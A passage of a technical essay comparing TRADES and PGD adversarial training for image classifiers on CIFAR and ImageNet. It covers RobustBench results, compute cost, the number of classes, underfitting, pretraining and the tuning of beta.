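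Of the five agents' methods, this one did best on both CIFAR sets and worst on MNIST. Its loss is weak evidence that TRADES is the default, because the agents had complete code for five baselines, including TRADES. Lyu and colleagues found that agents, especially weaker ones, mostly recombine parts of the baselines they see, and this loss fits that description. GPT-5.4 had the same baselines and wrote a loss based on the margin between logits, with a weight of 1.2 on its main attack term. Its attack still starts from Gaussian noise of size 0.001, as in Algorithm 1 of the TRADES paper.

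### Is the threat model realistic?

All these rankings depend on an epsilon-ball of radius 8/255. Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that this setting is unrealistic, because AutoAttack changes images so strongly at this radius that simple detectors, and even people, can spot nearly all of them. They argued that a real attacker would want to avoid detection and would choose a subtler method. They also doubted that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's carry over to larger ones.

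Croce and colleagues had already answered a broader criticism of small pixel changes by describing robustness to them as necessary but not sufficient. They keep separate leaderboards for blur, noise and other everyday corruptions. They also point to benefits unrelated to attackers. For example, robust networks can be better starting points for training on other tasks, and their decisions can be easier to interpret.

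The objection about detection is weaker against a white-box attacker, who can try to fool the detector along with the classifier. This supports RobustBench as a measure of a basic property of networks, but it doesn't show that anyone would attack a real system this way. A company that expects altered road signs or rotated photographs learns little from a score of 73.71%. The invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found raise a more specific objection. For about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, the benchmark scores the record network against a label that no longer fits the attacked picture.

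## ImageNet: a different record

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs, which are usually given to networks at 224 by 224 pixels. The usual ε is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10. Most leading CIFAR networks are trained with the TRADES loss, but most of the best ImageNet networks published up to 2023 were trained with PGD adversarial training.

### The loss behind the leading networks

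Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared the accuracy of 36 robust networks under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. They trained 18 of the networks themselves, using cross-entropy on images perturbed by a two- or three-step attack.

Two other groups in the comparison also used PGD adversarial training. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) used one attack step for most of their networks and two for the largest. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used three steps.

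These three groups trained nine of the ten most robust networks in the comparison. The tenth is a vision transformer (a network that cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others) by Rebuffi and colleagues. Singh and colleagues list its attack steps but not its loss. So at least nine of the ten did not use TRADES. The count stops in 2023, and it doesn't show how many of the 30 ImageNet networks that Bunzel counted on RobustBench in July 2026 used TRADES.

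The table shows some of the 36 networks, with the two errors calculated from the accuracies. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and ViT, Swin and XCiT are vision transformers. A convolutional stem is a few small convolutions that replace the layer that cuts the picture into patches.

| Network | Trained by | Natural / AutoAttack accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
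| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 75.18% / 56.28% | 24.82% | 18.90% |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 76.16% / 56.16% | 23.84% | 20.00% |
| ViT-B | Rebuffi and colleagues | 76.62% / 53.50% | 23.38% | 23.12% |
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 73.76% / 47.60% | 26.24% | 26.16% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | Salman and colleagues | 68.82% / 38.12% | 31.18% | 30.70% |

Liu and colleagues reported a higher figure for a larger network, Swin-L, which reached 79.7% natural accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack. They tested on only 1,000 images. Their Swin-B scored 57.3% on that sample, about a point more than Singh and colleagues measured on 5,000 images, so the Swin-L figure is probably a little high too.

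Most of the progress in the table came from new architectures and training recipes. Debenedetti and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of one architecture, XCiT-S12, from 28.70% to 41.78% without changing the loss. Increasing ε gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.66 points, weakening the data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) added 9.42, and making the weight decay ten times as large added 3.00. TRADES adds one or two points on CIFAR-10, which researchers could easily have left for later when other changes offered larger gains.

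### How the two losses compare

None of these three groups trained the same ImageNet network with both losses. Liu and colleagues come closest to a systematic test of training choices, but they varied augmentation, regularisation, weight averaging and pretraining, so their results don't show whether the measured lead of TRADES on CIFAR-10 holds on ImageNet. The one direct report of TRADES on ImageNet comes from Wu, Goldstein and colleagues, who proposed THAT. They found that TRADES training was unstable and did not converge.

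Fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one dataset trains briefly on another, allows an indirect comparison of TRADES and PGD adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet networks, which they had made robust at ε = 8/255, on the CIFAR sets for 20 epochs using TRADES with a ten-step attack. Singh and colleagues did nearly the same with their own networks, also for 20 epochs with ten steps, but used PGD adversarial training. Both tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. Each cell gives natural and robust accuracy.

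| Dataset and network size | TRADES, XCiT | PGD adversarial training, ConvNeXt with convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, under 30 million weights | 90.06% / 56.14% | 92.72% / 55.97% |
| CIFAR-10, about 90 to 100 million | 91.73% / 57.58% | 93.55% / 58.17% |
| CIFAR-100, under 30 million | 67.34% / 32.19% | 72.32% / 32.30% |
| CIFAR-100, about 90 to 100 million | 70.76% / 35.08% | 74.83% / 34.24% |

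Robust accuracy differs by less than a point in every row, while natural accuracy is 1.8 to 5.0 points higher with PGD adversarial training. This isn't clear evidence against TRADES, because the networks also differ in architecture and in how good they were before fine-tuning, and the table can't separate these effects. On ImageNet at 8/255, Singh and colleagues' networks started about 4.5 points ahead in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was about level after fine-tuning on CIFAR, so TRADES may have made up some of that gap.

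### Computing cost

Limited computing power is the best-documented reason for leaving TRADES out. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021), a paper on a different training objective, uses TRADES as a baseline on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it keeps only PGD adversarial training from those baselines and gives a shortage of computing resources as the reason. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise say they used TRADES on the CIFAR datasets because the images are small and low-resolution.

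An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, and the ImageNet training set has about 25 times as many images. Even with one-step attacks, training the XCiT-S12 network took 19.5 hours on 64 Google TPUv4 cores. Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours for their whole study.

The KL penalty adds only a small part of the computation in TRADES. Singh and colleagues measure training computation in passes through the network per training image. One epoch of PGD adversarial training with *k* attack steps needs *k* + 1 passes, and TRADES needs about one more, for the clean image. With ten steps that is 12 passes instead of 11, and with two steps it is 4 instead of 3, or a third more.

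TRADES would take a third more computing. Singh and colleagues used that much extra computing for a third attack step, which raised the robust accuracy of their small ConvNeXt from 49.46% to 50.16% and that of their large one from 56.14% to 56.28%. If TRADES gained one or two points on ImageNet, as it does on CIFAR-10, it would be a better use of the extra computing.

The larger studies also had enough compute for ten-step TRADES. Fifty epochs would need about 600 passes, while their longest runs used 900 to 1,200. Limited compute therefore explains well why a group with few machines would not run TRADES, and why there are no long ten-step runs, but not why the larger studies lack a two-step version.

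Few-step attacks may suit TRADES less well, though, so the need to save compute could indirectly put it at a disadvantage. The TRADES attack has to begin with a small random offset, which in the 2019 code is about one sixteenth of the radius at ε = 4/255. The direction of the first step depends heavily on this offset, and an attack of one or two steps has few chances to correct it. A larger offset might help. Debenedetti and colleagues started their one-step attack from a random point anywhere in the ball.

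On the other hand, when Debenedetti and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at ε = 8/255, they saw label leaking, in which a network learns to read the true label from the perturbation because the attack used that label to compute it. They had to add a second step. The TRADES attack doesn't use the label, so it can't leak it this way. Both arguments are conjectures about ImageNet, because none of these groups tried a few-step TRADES attack there.

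### A thousand classes

Wu, Goldstein and colleagues blamed the failure of TRADES on the many tiny probabilities in the KL penalty. These can matter only when the unlikely classes together have a substantial share of the probability, and they could then divert the attack.

Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the remaining 999 classes. An attack leaves the true class at 0.5, halves the probability of half the other classes and raises the rest by 50%. The predicted label has not changed, and no other class comes anywhere near the top. The loss in PGD adversarial training stays at −log 0.5 = 0.693. But the KL divergence is

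$$0.25\log 2+0.25\log\tfrac{2}{3}\approx 0.072,$$

which adds 0.43 to the TRADES loss at beta = 6. The attack can raise the penalty, and the weight update can lower it, by moving probability among classes that have no bearing on the prediction.

If the unlikely classes hold only 0.05 in total, the same shift adds 0.04, so the effect is small for a confident network. Robust ImageNet networks are probably less confident than that on many pictures, since they misclassify about a quarter of unmodified ones. Common training choices such as label smoothing also lower confidence. Singh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used label smoothing, which replaces the label "100% cat" with something like "90% cat" and shares the rest among all classes.

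Results on smaller datasets only partly support this explanation. Li and colleagues found more unstable TRADES runs as the number of classes grew, but hardly any at beta = 6. TRADES also holds the CIFAR-100 record, and networks trained with it won the 2018 contest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. If the number of classes is the problem, it must become serious somewhere between 200 and 1,000 classes, and nobody has shown where.

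### Underfitting or overfitting

Another proposed reason is that networks overfit CIFAR but underfit ImageNet. A penalty that smooths predictions would then help on CIFAR but hurt on ImageNet, where the network already fits its training images poorly. The evidence for this explanation is mixed.

Some results do look like underfitting. Debenedetti and colleagues got most of their gain by weakening the augmentation, which makes the training images easier to fit. They argue that strong augmentation uses up the network's capacity without improving its results on new images. Singh and colleagues lengthened training from 50 to 300 epochs, and robust accuracy rose by 2.0 to 5.7 points for all six architectures they tried. However, they kept the checkpoint that was most robust on held-out images, which would hide a decline late in training.

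Other results point to overfitting, which Rice and colleagues had already found on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR. When Liu and colleagues added Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, to the training of Swin-S, the model's robust accuracy rose from 49.7% to 54.9%. They attributed the gain to reduced overfitting.

The disagreement about augmentation probably comes from differences in the networks and their starting points. When Singh and colleagues started with networks that had already finished ordinary training, heavy augmentation raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T by 4.9 points and changed that of ViT-S by only 0.1. Their ConvNeXt training with heavy augmentation failed when it started from random weights.

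TRADES could still be the right loss for ImageNet networks even if they underfit. On CIFAR-10, its lead over PGD adversarial training stayed at about one point when extra images made overfitting less likely, and the record-holding networks still use it.

### Starting from a trained network

Adversarial training on ImageNet can fail early, and much of the recent work has focused on how to start it. Singh and colleagues initialised each network with weights from ordinary training on the same ImageNet images instead of random weights. This raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 41.6% for ConvNeXt-T and from 34.4% to 44.3% for ViT-S with a convolutional stem. Natural accuracy rose by 5.4 and 8.4 points, respectively.

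Dong and colleagues found that TRADES starts out much like ordinary training. A network that has already had ordinary training doesn't need that gentle start, and increasing ε gradually provides a similar one. It is reasonable to guess that these techniques removed part of the advantage of TRADES, but testing this would require training with both losses from the same starting weights. The guess is also hard to reconcile with the failed runs of Wu, Goldstein and colleagues, since a gentle start should have made TRADES easier to train.

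Pretraining on more data did not help further. The two groups made four comparisons using weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, and robust accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points in each. When Liu and colleagues used the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, robust accuracy fell from 49.7% to 42.8%.

### The smaller share of boundary error

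A further possible reason is that natural error is larger than boundary error in every row of the table of leading networks. By contrast, the published TRADES network on CIFAR-10 has a boundary error about twice its natural error. TRADES gains by reducing boundary error, so it has less room to improve robustness when that is the smaller part.

In the comparison on equal terms on CIFAR-10, TRADES cut the boundary error of WRN-34-10 by about a tenth and raised its natural error by 1.90 points. As a rough estimate, the same proportional cut would remove about 2.0 points from the 18.90% boundary error of the best ConvNeXt-B. Robust error would hardly change if natural error again rose by 1.90 points, but it would increase if natural error rose in proportion to its higher starting level, by about 3.7 points.

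This is conjecture, since the proportions may not carry over from one dataset to another. At ε = 8/255, the ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues has 71.7% natural and 33.2% robust accuracy, so its boundary error of 38.5% exceeds its natural error of 28.3%. If the conjecture holds, TRADES should therefore compare better with PGD adversarial training on ImageNet at 8/255 than at 4/255.

### An untuned beta

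The last suggestion is that TRADES needs a different beta on ImageNet and that nobody has spent the compute to find it. The usual value of 6 comes from CIFAR-10, and even there Wu, Chen and colleagues found that the best value varies with network width.

Other settings have failed to carry over between ImageNet recipes. A weight decay of 0.5 gave Debenedetti and colleagues their last three points of robust accuracy. When Singh and colleagues tried the same value with pretrained weights and heavy augmentation, their small ConvNeXt's robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 27.5%. Liu and colleagues got their best result with no weight decay.

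Tuning takes a lot of compute at this scale. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that their search over recipes would have taken 2,632 TPU-hours on the full dataset, so they ran it on 100 of the 1,000 classes. Trying six values of beta for XCiT-S12 would take about five days on their 64 cores, even if TRADES were as fast as their one-step training. PGD adversarial training has no beta to tune, which makes it the safer choice for anyone with only enough compute for one run.
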